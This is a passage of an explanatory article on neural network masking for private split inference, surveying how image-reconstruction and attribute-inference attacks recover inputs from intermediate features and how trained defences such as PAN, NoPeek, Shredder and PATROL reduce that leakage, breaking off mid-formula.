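# Neural network masking for private split inference on edge devices

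## What is split inference, and what is the device trying to hide?

Split inference runs one trained neural network on two machines. A phone, camera or sensor runs the first part of the network and sends the resulting numbers over the internet to a server, which runs the rest. The user's photograph or recording stays on the device, but how private this is depends on how much of the original someone could work out from the numbers sent. Neural network masking tries to keep that amount small while still letting the server produce a useful result.

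A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which performs an operation on numbers and passes the result to the next. In a network for images, convolution layers slide small learned filters across the image and record how strongly each filter responds at each place. Pooling layers shrink those outputs, for example by keeping only the largest value in each neighbourhood. Activation layers apply a simple function to every number separately, and fully connected layers, usually near the end, combine everything into a score for each possible answer. Training sets the numbers inside the layers, called weights. Inference means running the trained network on a new input.

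Because the layers run in order, an engineer can cut the chain after any of them. If f is the whole network and x the input, then

f(x) = f_server(f_client(x)).

Here f_client is the client part, the layers that run on the device, and f_server is the server part. The split point is where the network is cut, and the features are the output of f_client, which the device sends to the server. Cutting the network does not change its final output, since the same operations run in the same order.

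Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026), in *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, split ResNet-18, a common image classifier, after the second of its four main groups of layers. A picture of 160 by 160 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 76,800 numbers. The device runs the layers before the split and sends the server the resulting features, which are 128 grids of 20 by 20, or 51,200 numbers. Each grid shows where in the scene one kind of pattern appeared. The server runs the other two groups of layers and a final fully connected layer, then returns one of ten categories, which was correct 88.9% of the time in their tests. The server never receives the pixels, but the features take up more space than the uncompressed picture, about 102 kilobytes at 16 bits per feature value compared with 77 at 8 bits per colour value.

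### Why the network sits in two places

Running the whole network on the phone keeps a photograph from the server, but memory and power limit which networks a phone can run. Artificial Analysis' *Consumer Inference Systems* benchmark uses two flagship phones with 12 GB of memory to test language models that fit in 8 GB. According to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, one of Apple's 2026 on-device models has 20 billion parameters and uses 1 to 4 billion at a time, but three other models in the same family run on servers. Most devices have less memory than a flagship phone. *Mobile AI is different* (2026) estimates that an app on an 8 GB phone can reliably use about 2 GB, and warns that people will not download a model that is too large. Phones also have far less power available than datacenter systems, at 2 to 20 watts compared with 700 watts to 600 kilowatts, according to Artificial Analysis.

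Even if a phone could run the whole model, the model's owner may want to keep it secret. *PriMask* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2022) cites the cost of training one language model, 1.3 million US dollars, as a reason many companies keep their models on their own servers. With split inference, such a company has to share only the first few layers.

Split inference began as a way to save time and energy. In *Neurosurgeon*, Kang, Hauswald and colleagues (2017) timed the image classifier AlexNet on a 152-kilobyte picture. The server's graphics processor needed 6 milliseconds and the mobile device's needed 81, but uploading the picture took 95 milliseconds over Wi-Fi, 180 over LTE and more than 870 over 3G. When the server ran the model, the upload therefore accounted for nearly all of the wait. AlexNet's early convolution layers enlarge the data, the pooling layers shrink it again, and the fully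 connected layers at the end are slow to compute. Splitting the network after the last pooling layer let the device send little data and leave the slow layers to the server. Over Wi-Fi this was twice as fast as uploading the picture, and the best split for energy was 18% more efficient.

The Neurosurgeon system automatically chooses where to split the network. It predicts how long each layer will take on each machine, adds the time needed to send that layer's output over the current connection, and picks the split point with the smallest total time. It can minimise the device's energy use in the same way.

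By that standard, it is often best not to split the network at all. Kang and colleagues tested eight networks on three kinds of connection and two mobile processors, for 48 combinations. When Neurosurgeon aimed for the shortest delay, it chose a split point in the middle of the network only once. In the other 47 cases it either sent the raw input or ran everything on the device. That hardware is now old, and *Energy-Aware Deep Learning on Resource-Constrained Hardware* (2025), a survey, describes running everything on one side as typically not optimal, with the best split point depending on the network, the task, the bandwidth and the device. Still, a split point that suits privacy may not save time or battery.

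Privacy was at first a side benefit of split inference. *Distributed Deep Neural Networks over the Cloud, the Edge and End Devices* (2017) listed data privacy among the things that spreading a network across machines would "naturally enhance". *Shared Mobile-Cloud Inference for Collaborative Intelligence*, the abstract of a conference demonstration, gave the usual reason, "because the original signal never leaves the mobile". The signal does stay on the device, but Hoefler and colleagues point out that features "are not private by construction". The device computes them from the signal, and nothing in the set-up prevents someone from trying to reverse that computation.

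### What counts as masking

Jiang and colleagues use the term neural network masking to mean masking data with several layers of a neural network. The data owner runs those layers and sends only their output to the remote network, which works on this masked data. The mask can be the network's own first layers, either unchanged or retrained to reveal less. It can also be an extra network, as in PriMask, where each device puts a small secret network in front of an unchanged remote model.

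The word "masking" has two other common meanings in machine learning, neither related to hiding data from a server. Masking weights means switching off some of a network's connections, often to make the network smaller. Masking words means blanking out parts of a text so that a language model can learn by guessing them.

### Who might be looking

An eavesdropper might intercept the features on their way to the server. Ordinary encryption deals with this, because the device scrambles the features and only the server holds the key. But the server has to unscramble them before it can run its layers, and from then on whoever operates it has the features in readable form. As Samragh, Triastcyn and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Information Obfuscation for Split Inference of Neural Networks*, point out, such encryption protects data in transmission and does nothing against a curious server.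 (Some forms of encryption let a server compute without unscrambling, at a heavy cost in time and data.)

Masking is mainly a defense against the server, which most of the research assumes is honest but curious. This means the operator runs the task correctly and returns the true answer, but also tries to learn more about the input from the data the device sends. The assumption excludes operators who tamper with the protocol. Jiang and colleagues also consider collusion, where users may give the operator their masks, perhaps for money, or the operator may sign up as a user to get one. Either kind of leak exposes every user if all devices share the same mask.

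How far a curious operator gets depends on what else they have. He, Zhang and Lee (2019), in *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*, distinguish three situations:

- In the white-box setting the attacker knows the structure and weights of the client part. Their attack then needs no training data and no queries: it searches for an image whose features match the ones received.
- In the black-box setting the attacker cannot see the weights but can feed inputs through the client part and collect the features that come out. With enough pairs, the attacker can train a second network to turn features back into images.
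- In the query-free setting the attacker has neither the weights nor that access, and first has to build a substitute for the client part. For this the attacker needs at least some data distributed like the original training data.

Whether the server's operator knows the client part of the model depends on who owns the model. For He and colleagues, the owner controls the device and rents a server from someone else, so the server's operator may well know little about the client part. Samragh and colleagues describe the more familiar case, in which a company trains the model, gives the first layers to its customers and runs the rest itself. The company then knows the client part because it made it. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore takes the white-box setting as its main case. In such a service, a mask has to withstand someone who knows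 the layers, or the device needs something that the company does not know.

Auxiliary data, meaning examples that resemble the user's, gives an attacker a separate advantage and is easy to get. An attacker targeting a face recognition service can download public photographs of other faces, as Qiu and colleagues assume. The collection can be small. On one heavily thinned-out form of features, Hoefler and colleagues found that a trained attacker with 100 images beat a white-box attacker with none.

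### Two kinds of harm

Jiang and colleagues distinguish two attacks the operator might attempt: reconstruction, which aims to recover the input itself, such as a photograph or recording, and attribute inference, which aims to reveal one private fact about the user. A voice request carries hints of the speaker's age, gender and mood, and Samragh and colleagues give the example of a face that unlocks a phone and also shows the owner's mood or makeup. An attacker can infer such a fact without reconstructing the input, by training a classifier directly on features labelled with the attribute. A mask that blurs every reconstruction may therefore still reveal the attribute. Neither attack concerns the answer to the task, which the server in this set-up computes and so knows.

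### Measuring the leak

For reconstruction, researchers compare the attacker's image with the original. The simplest score is mean squared error (MSE), which *Guarding the Middle* (2026) defines as the average squared difference between matching pixels. For an original x and a reconstruction y of N pixels each, that is

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{(x_1-y_1)^2+(x_2-y_2)^2+\dots+(x_N-y_N)^2}{N}.$$

If an image has four pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and the attacker reconstructs them as 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the pixels are off by 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The squared errors are 0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.04. They add up to 0.06, and dividing by the four pixels gives an MSE of 0.015. A higher MSE means a worse reconstruction and so better privacy.

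Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same error on a logarithmic scale, in decibels. For pixels between 0 and 1, *LightSplit* (2026) computes it as −10 log₁₀(MSE), giving 18.2 dB in the example. A lower PSNR means more privacy. PSNR is practical because it doesn't depend on the pixel scale. With pixel values from 0 to 255, the MSE of these four pixels would be about 975, but the PSNR would still be 18.2 dB.

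Both scores treat every pixel separately, and people do not look at pictures that way. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the average brightness of two images (μ), how much each varies (σ²) and whether they vary together (the covariance σ_xy):

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\times\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}$$

C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1, and *MAUI* (2025) gives the full range as −1 to 1. Without the constants, the attacker's four pixels score about 0.80. If the attacker's only error had instead been to make every pixel about 0.1225 brighter, the MSE would again be 0.015, but the SSIM would be 0.98, which is much closer to how a viewer would judge the picture. Some papers also report LPIPS, which measures the distance between two images as another neural network represents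 them. A higher LPIPS means more privacy.

An attacker can score above zero on SSIM without any information about the input. When Hoefler and colleagues ran their trained attacker on data that carried no such information, it scored 0.14 on small natural photographs and 0.28 on cropped faces. The score was higher for faces because a typical face resembles any other face. An SSIM of 0.28 therefore means the attacker failed completely on the faces but partially succeeded on the photographs.

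Image scores are also a poor measure of whether anyone could recognise the person, so *Conditional Imaging for Privacy-Preserving Visual Sensing* (2026) measures identity separately. For unauthorised reconstructions, it does this only where a detector still finds a face, so its figure reflects only the attacker's better results. *PrivHAR-Bench* (2026), a test set for recognising actions in video, counts how often a detector no longer finds a face.

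The re-identification rate most directly measures whether a reconstructed face reveals who the person is. Hoefler and colleagues gave each reconstruction to a face recognition network, which searched for the closest match in a gallery with one photograph of each of 211 people. The gallery never included the photograph under attack. The rank-1 rate is how often the right person came first, and the rank-5 rate is how often they were among the first five. Random guessing would give 0.47% and about 2.4%, respectively. One set of reconstructions with an SSIM of 0.50 had a rank-1 rate of only 1.1%, so it kept some facial structure but almost nothing that identified the person. Another set, with an SSIM of 0.75, reached 24.5%.

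For attribute inference, the measure is the attacker's accuracy, which should be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common value.

Every test of a mask also needs to measure task accuracy, which is how often the server still gives the right answer, because a device that sent random numbers would do very well on all of these scores but be useless. The accuracy lost by masking is usually given in percentage points. How to interpret the results depends on whether the researchers retrained the server part to suit the masked features. Hoefler and colleagues deliberately left theirs unchanged, and they caution that a low score then shows only that this server can no longer use the information. An attacker who trains their own network on the same features may still be able to use it.

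## How much do ordinary first layers hide?

The early layers of an ordinary image network hide very little. A first convolution layer often has 64 filters, which replace the three colour values at each pixel with up to 64 numbers. ReLU, the most common activation function, loses some information by turning every negative number into zero, and pooling discards more. But these layers are trained for accuracy, and that training doesn't penalise them for keeping a face or a street sign. In *Privacy Vulnerability of Split Computing to Data-Free Model Inversion Attacks*, Dong, Yin and colleagues (2022) set out to debunk the usual assumption in earlier work that sending features instead of images protects privacy.

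### Working backwards from the features

An attacker who has the client part can search for the input. They start from a plain grey image, run it through the client part and compare the result with the features the device sent. They then calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the mismatch, adjust all the pixels to reduce it, and repeat. In the version He and colleagues published in 2019, the attacker looks for the image x that minimises

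$$\lVert f_{\mathrm{client}}(x)-h\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(x)$$

Here h is the features received, so the first term measures the mismatch. Total variation (TV) sums the differences between neighbouring pixels. The attacker needs it because many images can produce nearly the same features, and most of them look like speckled noise. The TV term favours smooth images, and λ sets how strongly. After a deep split the features determine less of the image, so λ has to be larger. He and colleagues took 500 steps per image for early layers and 5,000 for deep ones.

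The other approach, which also works in the black-box setting, is to train a decoder that turns features back into images. Training takes time, but it happens only once, and the decoder then needs a single pass for each stolen set of features. The drawback is that the reconstructed images are blurry. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, 2026) explains that a decoder trained on squared pixel error returns roughly the average of all the images that share the same features. For example, if an edge could be in either of two places, the decoder blurs it across both.

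He and colleagues tried both approaches on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, using a network with six convolution layers and two fully connected layers. They counted a reconstruction as unrecognisable if its SSIM was below 0.3.

| What the attacker has | SSIM after layer 1 | After layer 4 | After layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the client part (search) | 0.996 | 0.694 | 0.163 |
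| Queries and similar photographs (decoder) | 0.999 | 0.680 | 0.220 |
| Queries and random noise (decoder) | 1.000 | 0.293 | 0.044 |
| Similar photographs and the layer structure, no queries (search) | 0.915 | 0.172 | 0.010 |

After one layer, even a decoder trained only on random noise reproduced the photographs almost perfectly. By the fourth layer, the quality of the reconstruction depended on whether the attacker had similar photographs to train on. The attacker in the last row built a substitute for the client part by attaching new first layers to the server part they already had and training them until the combined network classified pictures correctly. They then ran the search on the substitute. This worked well only on the first layer's output, probably because many different first parts can lead to the right answer.

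He et al. advised keeping at least one fully connected layer on the device. Each output of such a layer depends on the whole image, and there are usually far fewer outputs than inputs. The advice makes sense, but they tested it on handwritten digits with their weakest attacker, who could neither see the model's weights nor query it. All their attackers also relied on a very crude model of what photographs look like.

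### Attackers with an image generator

Qiu and colleagues replaced that crude idea with StyleGAN2, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic face. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), meaning it was trained against a second network that learned to distinguish its images from real ones. The attacker adjusts the input numbers, instead of individual pixels, until the generated face produces features like the stolen ones.

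This keeps the result looking like a face, but the generator may not be able to produce the particular face in the photograph. The attacker therefore continues inside the generator, one block at a time, directly adjusting the numbers passed between blocks. The early blocks control overall shape and the later ones control fine detail. A limit on how much the numbers can change keeps the image from becoming badly distorted.

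On 64-by-64-pixel faces and a ResNet-18 classifier, this attack reached SSIMs of 0.945, 0.857 and 0.697 at three increasingly deep split points. In the same tests, the pixel search by He and colleagues scored 0.731, 0.603 and 0.310. Their plain decoder scored 0.764, 0.694 and 0.642, which is close to the GAN at the deepest split. Much of the advantage over pixel search at that depth seems to come from training on other faces, with or without a generator.

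The attack also has limits. The SSIM at the deepest split fell to 0.537 when the generator was trained on a different collection of faces. Without the weights, the attacker could not calculate which way to adjust the numbers and had to use trial and error, and the score at the shallowest split dropped from 0.945 to 0.591. On small photographs of animals and vehicles, the score was only 0.362 at the shallowest split and 0.162 at the deepest. That last score is close to the 0.14 that Hoefler and colleagues' attacker got on small photographs with no information at all, although the comparison is rough because the two attackers differ.

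*What Your Features Reveal* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) presents FIA-Flow, an attack that works without the weights and on photographs of all kinds. The attacker queries the client part with 4,096 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and keeps the resulting pairs of images and features. The rest of the attacker's knowledge of photographs comes from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public image generator.

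Stable Diffusion works on compressed images. An autoencoder shrinks each picture to a small grid of numbers, called a latent, and can expand a latent back into a picture. FIA-Flow first trains an alignment network to convert features into a rough latent, z_s, that is as close as possible to the picture's true latent, z_x. Expanding z_s directly gives a blurry image, because the autoencoder learned to expand only the latents of real photographs.

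A second network, adapted from Stable Diffusion, corrects this. During training it sees points on the straight line between the rough latent and the true one,

$$z_t=(1-t)\,z_s+t\,z_x,$$

and learns to predict the direction of travel, z_x − z_s. This technique is called flow matching. To attack a new picture, the network predicts the direction v at the starting point and moves the whole way in one step, to z_s + v. The autoencoder then expands the result into an image. Ren and colleagues left the generator's own weights frozen and trained only a small add-on, and the alignment network had already done much of the work, so a few thousand pairs were enough.

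They tested the attack on 1,000 new ImageNet pictures and several networks. For ResNet-50, the table compares an early split, after the first of its four groups of layers, with a split after the last group, which leaves little more than the final fully connected layer to run on the server. "Recognised" means that a classifier gave the reconstruction the original picture's correct label. The first three methods need the weights and run a new search for every picture. Deep Image Prior searches by adjusting the weights of an untrained network that produces the image, and the self-guided version is a later refinement.

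| Attack | Recognised, early split | SSIM, early split | Recognised, last group | SSIM, last group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search from 2015 | 13.4% | 0.603 | 0.0% | 0.504 |
| Deep Image Prior | 61.0% | 0.706 | 27.3% | 0.453 |
| Self-guided Deep Image Prior | 65.2% | 0.754 | 8.1% | 0.309 |
| FIA-Flow, alignment only | 64.3% | 0.810 | 4.4% | 0.603 |
| FIA-Flow | 71.3% | 0.814 | 36.8% | 0.584 |

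A ResNet-50 correctly classifies roughly 76 to 81% of the original ImageNet pictures, depending on how it was trained, so 71.3% is close to the most one could expect. FIA-Flow also needed surprisingly little data. With only 128 training pairs, the classifier still recognised 27.7% of the reconstructions from the last group, about the same as for Deep Image Prior, which has access to the weights.

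With an early split, keeping the picture on the device does not make the features private, because someone who can query the client part a few thousand times can recover most of the picture from them. The results for the last group are harder to interpret.

### Recovered or invented?

A reconstruction can be sharp and realistic but wrong. If the features show that a car has a number plate but not what is on it, an image generator will still draw a plate, perhaps with legible but made-up characters.

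Perera and colleagues build their attack around this problem. For each set of features, their first network predicts a range of possible latents instead of a single one, described by a centre, a spread, and how neighbouring values vary together. The attacker draws one latent at random, and a second network, guided by the features at every step, turns it into a finished image. Another draw gives another image for the same features. If a detail changes between draws, the attacker could not determine it from the features. Even a detail that stays the same may be wrong, because the generator may make the same error every time.

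Their tests on five networks also show how much depends on the measure. The figures here are for ConvNeXt, an image classifier:

- A score called MUSIQ rates how good an image looks without comparing it to the original. It gave first place to an older method, FeatInv, whose images were about twice as far from the originals on LPIPS as those of Perera and colleagues (0.346 against 0.171). A score of this kind cannot detect invention.
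- Another check is to run the reconstruction through the client part and see whether the same features come out. Invented detail passes this check whenever the client part ignores that detail.
- PSNR does use the original, but it rewards blur. FIA-Flow's alignment step alone scored 21.8 dB, against 20.8 for Perera and colleagues' full method. Yet when a separate model tried to outline the objects in the reconstructions, it scored 29.4% on the blurry images and 65.9% on the sharp ones.

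The recognition rate also has a weakness, because it only tests whether a reconstruction shows the right category. The server learns the category anyway, since ResNet-50's task is to name it for each ImageNet picture. If the features from the last group indicate a golden retriever, a generator can draw any golden retriever and count as successful. The 36.8% rate is therefore weak evidence that the attacker recovered the particular dog, the room or the person holding the lead. A ResNet-50, the same kind of network as the one under attack, also judged the reconstructions, which may have inflated the rate. When Ren and colleagues had a vision-language model describe the originals and the reconstructions, the main object matched in only 18.0% of cases for the last group, compared with 70.1% for the early split. The early split's PSNR was also high, at 30 dB, so the attacker had recovered the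 actual picture and not just its category.

A better test is whether a reconstruction reveals something the server does not need to know. Ren and colleagues came closer to this with street and household scenes from COCO, a dataset they had not used for training. They ran an object detector on each original and its reconstruction and measured how well the two results agreed. FIA-Flow scored 69.0%, and the best older method scored 50.4%.

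For faces, the natural test is whether a reconstruction reveals who the person is. *DecoyFace* (2026), which proposes a defense for face recognition, concludes from FIA-Flow and a similar attack called DRAG that features are enough to recover identifiable faces. That may well be true of early layers, but FIA-Flow's measures cover objects and image quality, and Qiu and colleagues' cover image similarity. Hoefler and colleagues' re-identification test is more direct. In that test, even reconstructions with an SSIM of 0.75 led to the right person only about a quarter of the time.

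### Why a deeper split does not always help

He et al. found that reconstructions get worse as the device runs more layers. Liu, Zhu et al. (2026) report in *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* that this effect depends heavily on the network. They trained plain decoders, without an image generator, at many depths of several networks, using CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged to 64 by 64 pixels.

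In IR-152, a very deep relative of ResNet-50, the SSIM barely changed over 23 blocks, from 0.785 after block 25 to 0.783 after block 48. It then fell to 0.533 at block 49, where the feature grid shrinks from 8 by 8 to 4 by 4. VGG19, an older design, lost detail much sooner. Its SSIM was 0.81 at step 17, 0.56 at step 26, 0.45 at step 30 and 0.25 at step 39, counting activations and pooling as separate steps. The features at steps 17 and 26 are the same size, so the drop between them cannot come from sending fewer numbers.

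Residual networks such as IR-152 and ResNet-50 differ from VGG19 mainly in that they add each block's input back to its output, which carries detail past layers that might otherwise discard it. A vision transformer (ViT) keeps even more detail because it divides the picture into small patches and carries a separate list of numbers for each patch through every layer. Liu and colleagues reconstructed pictures accurately even from the last layer of a six-layer ViT. *Position Matters* (Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi, 2026) reports an average SSIM of 0.700 for plain decoders trained at each of 11 split points in the larger ViT-B/16.

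According to Liu and colleagues, depth protects a picture only once the features represent its category rather than the individual picture. An engineer can find that point by measuring how far the features of pictures in the same category lie from their average, and looking for the layer where this distance suddenly shrinks. The point depends on the data. In VGG19, it came at around step 43 for handwritten characters, which are simple and mostly blank, but reconstructions of faces began to fail at around step 26.

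FIA-Flow's results on ResNet-50 fit this pattern, even with a much stronger attacker. The classifier recognised 71.3%, 71.0% and 69.8% of reconstructions when the split came after the first, second and third groups of layers, and 36.8% when it came after the fourth. Moving the split from the first group to the third makes the device do much more work and adds almost no privacy by this measure.

The effect of pretraining is less clear. Perera and colleagues tested five networks: two trained to classify images, one trained on images without labels, and two trained to match images with text. All five leaked, and for each one an independent model gave the reconstruction the same label as the original in 79 to 81% of cases. Qiu and colleagues report that their attack did worst on CLIP-RN50, a network trained on images and text, and suggest that its training might be the reason. At the first split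 point, reconstructions from CLIP-RN50 had a lower PSNR than those from a ResNet-152 classifier (16.0 dB against 21.6) but a higher SSIM (0.825 against 0.711), and the two tests used different collections of faces. None of these comparisons changes the pretraining while keeping the rest of the network the same.

### The cost of running more layers

Liu and colleagues measured how long the device would take to run its part of the network for three of their splits. They used a desktop processor, so a phone or camera would take longer, but the proportions are still useful.

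| Split | SSIM of reconstruction | Share of weights on device | Data sent per picture | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, step 26 | 0.56 | 1.7% | 256 KB | 2.60 ms | 1.00 J |
| VGG19, step 30 | 0.45 | 2.5% | 128 KB | 2.65 ms | 1.25 J |
| IR-152, block 49 | 0.53 | 77.9% | 32 KB | 16.11 ms | 6.29 J |

Running four more steps of VGG19 on the device halves the data and makes reconstruction harder, while using a quarter more energy and almost no extra time. IR-152 needs five times as much energy as the later VGG19 split and still leaks slightly more by this measure. The device needs to hold few of VGG19's weights because most are in the fully connected layers at the end. Following He and colleagues' advice to keep a fully connected layer on the device would therefore require much more memory. Neither VGG19 split in the table reaches the level that He and colleagues called unrecognisable.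 Step 39 does, but the energy and time measurements do not extend that far.

In *P3SL*, Fan, Yoon and colleagues (2025) measured energy use on a real edge device, a small low-power computer called the Jetson Nano. They studied split learning, in which the device and the server train a network together. Their energy figures do not carry over to inference, because in training the device also has to update its own layers. In VGG16, moving the split from the first step to the tenth cut the data at the split to an eighth. The decline was uneven because pooling at the fifth step shrank the data and the next convolution enlarged it again, as in AlexNet.

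Running the additional layers used more energy than sending less data saved, so total consumption rose with depth. Peak power also rose, which Fan and colleagues warn can cause overheating, depending on the surrounding temperature. A small camera in a hot enclosure may have to stop after a few layers, and even the attacks from 2019 work well at that depth.

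## How can the first layers be trained to reveal less?

Ordinary training optimizes only for correct answers. To make the features more private, a designer can add a second term to the loss, the number that training minimizes, so that the loss also rises with what the features reveal. The server part usually trains at the same time and learns to work with the altered features. The device does no extra work once the service goes live, because its layers differ only in their weights. In *Privacy Adversarial Network*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2019) ran such client parts on a phone, and the parts took 26 to 102 milliseconds per input and at most 310 kilobytes of storage.

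### Training against a simulated attacker

In adversarial training, the designer trains an attacker alongside the mask and uses the attacker's success as the measure of what leaks. The Privacy Adversarial Network (PAN) consists of four networks. An encoder serves as the client part, and a task classifier stands in for the server part. The other two are attackers that receive the same features: a decoder that tries to rebuild the input, and a classifier that tries to name a private attribute, such as who is driving a car. Each round of training has two steps:

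1. **Update the attackers.** The training program computes features for a batch of examples. It adjusts the decoder to reduce its squared error and the attribute classifier to reduce its mistakes. It also adjusts the encoder and task classifier for accuracy. PAN repeats this step three times.
2. **Update the mask.** The program leaves the attackers as they are and adjusts the encoder and task classifier to minimise

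$$\lambda_1 L_{\mathrm{task}}-\lambda_2 L_{\mathrm{reconstruction}}-\lambda_3 L_{\mathrm{attribute}}$$

Each L is the error of one network. The minus signs make the total fall when the attackers do worse, and the three weights λ set how much each error counts.

Training has to alternate between the encoder and the attacker's decoder because a fixed decoder is too easy to defeat. Suppose the encoder changed the features so that the decoder produced a photographic negative. The squared error would be large, but the negative would keep every detail, and an attacker could recover the picture by retraining the decoder. Updating the decoder in the next round stops the encoder from relying on such changes, at least against the kind of attacker the designer simulates.

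When λ₂ and λ₃ are zero, this is ordinary training. As they increase, the encoder can at first discard detail that the task barely uses, such as the background, but eventually it can only discard detail that the task needs. Liu, Du and colleagues found no single best setting. Among the values they tried for the task weight λ₁, 0.3 gave the best balance for handwritten digits and 0.7 for everyday sounds.

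*InfoDecom* (Deng, Lu and Duan, 2026) describes a newer defence with a different privacy term. Raising the weight on that term from 1 to 20 reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75.7% to 72.5% and increased the attacker's MSE from 0.0822 to 0.0854, a small gain in privacy. Raising the weight to 60 increased the MSE by about as much again, to 0.0887, but reduced accuracy to 59.6%, a drop four times as large as the first.

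PAN's most concrete result comes from a test on photographs of drivers, in which the server had to recognise what the driver was doing while an attacker tried to identify the driver.

| What the device sends | Server recognises the behaviour | Attacker recognises the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Raw photograph | 98.2% | 93.6% |
| Ordinary features | 96.1% | 65.6% |
| PAN features | 99.1% | 23.1% |

The attacker's accuracy fell a long way but stayed above chance, which is about 4% if the attacker chooses among all 26 drivers in the dataset and 10% if it chooses among the 10 in this test. The test had only 80 photographs, so the server's three-point gain over ordinary features amounts to two or three photographs. Liu, Du and colleagues saw gains on larger tests too, and argued that a network generalises better once it loses irrelevant detail.

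Later comparisons of defences other than PAN do not show such a gain in accuracy. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, trained networks with seven of these defences. Every defence lowered accuracy on all three datasets for which they also report an undefended network.

### Other training signals

A simulated attacker makes training slower and less stable, so several groups looked for a quantity they could compute directly. NoPeek, by Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *NoPeek*, uses distance correlation. For a batch of pictures, the program measures the distance between every two pictures and between the features of the same two pictures. If pictures that lie far apart also have features that lie far apart, the features preserve the layout of the originals. Let A be the table of distances between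 pictures and B the table for features, both shifted so that every row and column averages zero. Then

$$\mathrm{dCor}^2=\frac{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}^2\;\sum_{i,j}B_{ij}^2}}$$

Distance correlation (dCor) lies between 0 and 1, as *Can We Use Split Learning on 1D CNN Models* (2020) notes when applying it to heart recordings. NoPeek minimises α₁ dCor + α₂ L_task, where L_task is the task loss and α₁ and α₂ are weights.

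Vepakomma and colleagues tested NoPeek with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, retinal scans and a face dataset, where the network predicted age, race and gender. Distance correlation fell from 0.6 to 0.22, with a much smaller loss of accuracy, and accuracy on the face task was 82%. They then trained a fresh decoder on the new features. Most of the faces it produced were unidentifiable and resembled the dataset's average face. They showed this mainly through sample pictures. A distance correlation of 0.22 also leaves some dependence that a better attacker could use.

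An older method uses *Siamese* networks, which run the same layers on two inputs and compare the outputs. *A Hybrid Deep Learning Architecture for Privacy-Preserving Mobile Analytics* (2017) takes a trained network and trains it further on pairs labelled similar or dissimilar. This moves the features of a similar pair together and those of a dissimilar pair apart. If the task is to detect smiles, the features of all smiling faces should end up near the same point, whoever the faces belong to.

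In practice, small differences between people remain in the features. To hide them, *Privacy-Preserving Deep Inference for Rich User Data on The Cloud* (2017) shrinks the features to fewer numbers in the last layer on the device and adds random noise before the first layer on the server expands them again. The shrinking layer can use principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the few directions in which the features vary most. According to the paper, shrinking hardly affects accuracy, and adding noise to the shrunken features gives a much better trade-off between accuracy and privacy with Siamese fine-tuning than without it.

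How well shrinking the features protects privacy on its own depends heavily on where the network is split. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Split Learning* (Higgins, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a ResNet-50. The server had to detect lipstick in photographs of faces while an attacker tried to detect hats. When the network was split after the twelfth of its 16 blocks, PCA could cut the features to five numbers without reducing the server's accuracy, and the attacker could only guess. When it was split after the eighth block, PCA gave little or no protection. This fits the earlier finding that depth helps only once the features represent categories rather than individual pictures.

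*Shredder* (2019) trains the noise and leaves the network's weights unchanged. It learns a collection of noise distributions offline, using a loss that balances lost information against lost accuracy. For each input, the device draws fresh noise from these distributions and adds it to the features. Unlike fixed noise, learned noise can be weaker where the task is sensitive. Deng and colleagues found that Shredder and NoPeek both gave a worse trade-off than their own method on a device that ran a single convolution layer.

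### Pruning to fit more layers

*PATROL* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines a simulated attacker with pruning, which removes parts of a network that contribute little. Pruning is meant to fit more layers on the device, since deeper layers carry more information about the task and less about the picture. During training, each channel or block has its output scaled by a multiplier, and the loss penalizes large multipliers. Useful parts keep large multipliers despite the penalty. At the end, *PATROL* removes every part whose multiplier is below a threshold.

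Two privacy terms guide the training. The first is the error of a simulated decoder, as in PAN, which the program retrains every tenth pass through the data. The second limits how much each block amplifies small changes, using the ratio

$$k=\frac{\lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert}{\lVert\delta\rVert}$$

for a small random change δ. If k is small, quite different pictures give almost the same features, so a small error in reading the features becomes a large error in the reconstruction.

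The test task was to recognise the same vehicle in photographs from different road cameras. These photographs may also show the driver. On VERI-Wild, a collection of 416,314 images, PATROL put four pruned blocks on the device instead of two full ones. The pruned blocks took 4.8 megabytes, compared with 2.9 for the full ones. Accuracy fell by 2 to 3%, and the attacker's SSIM fell by 11 to 12%. On VeRi, a smaller collection, SSIM fell by 20%, but accuracy also fell by 12.7%.

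Most of the protection came from the extra depth. On a device with room for one block, training with the two privacy terms but without pruning lowered neither PSNR nor SSIM, so training against a simulated attacker apparently cannot make a single block reveal much less. With room for two blocks, the same training lowered SSIM by 7.1%, and pruning the network so that four blocks fitted increased the reduction to 11.9%.

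### Newer losses

Several recent defences try to measure directly how much the features reveal about the input. The usual measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information is very hard to calculate for images, so the defences minimise an estimate of it or an upper bound on it.

Duan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Reimagining Mutual Information for Defense against Data Leakage in Collaborative Inference*, obtain their bound from a simulated decoder g. For a picture x, its features r and a random other picture x′, the privacy term works out, apart from constants, as

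$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x'-g(r)\rVert^2-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x-g(r)\rVert^2$$

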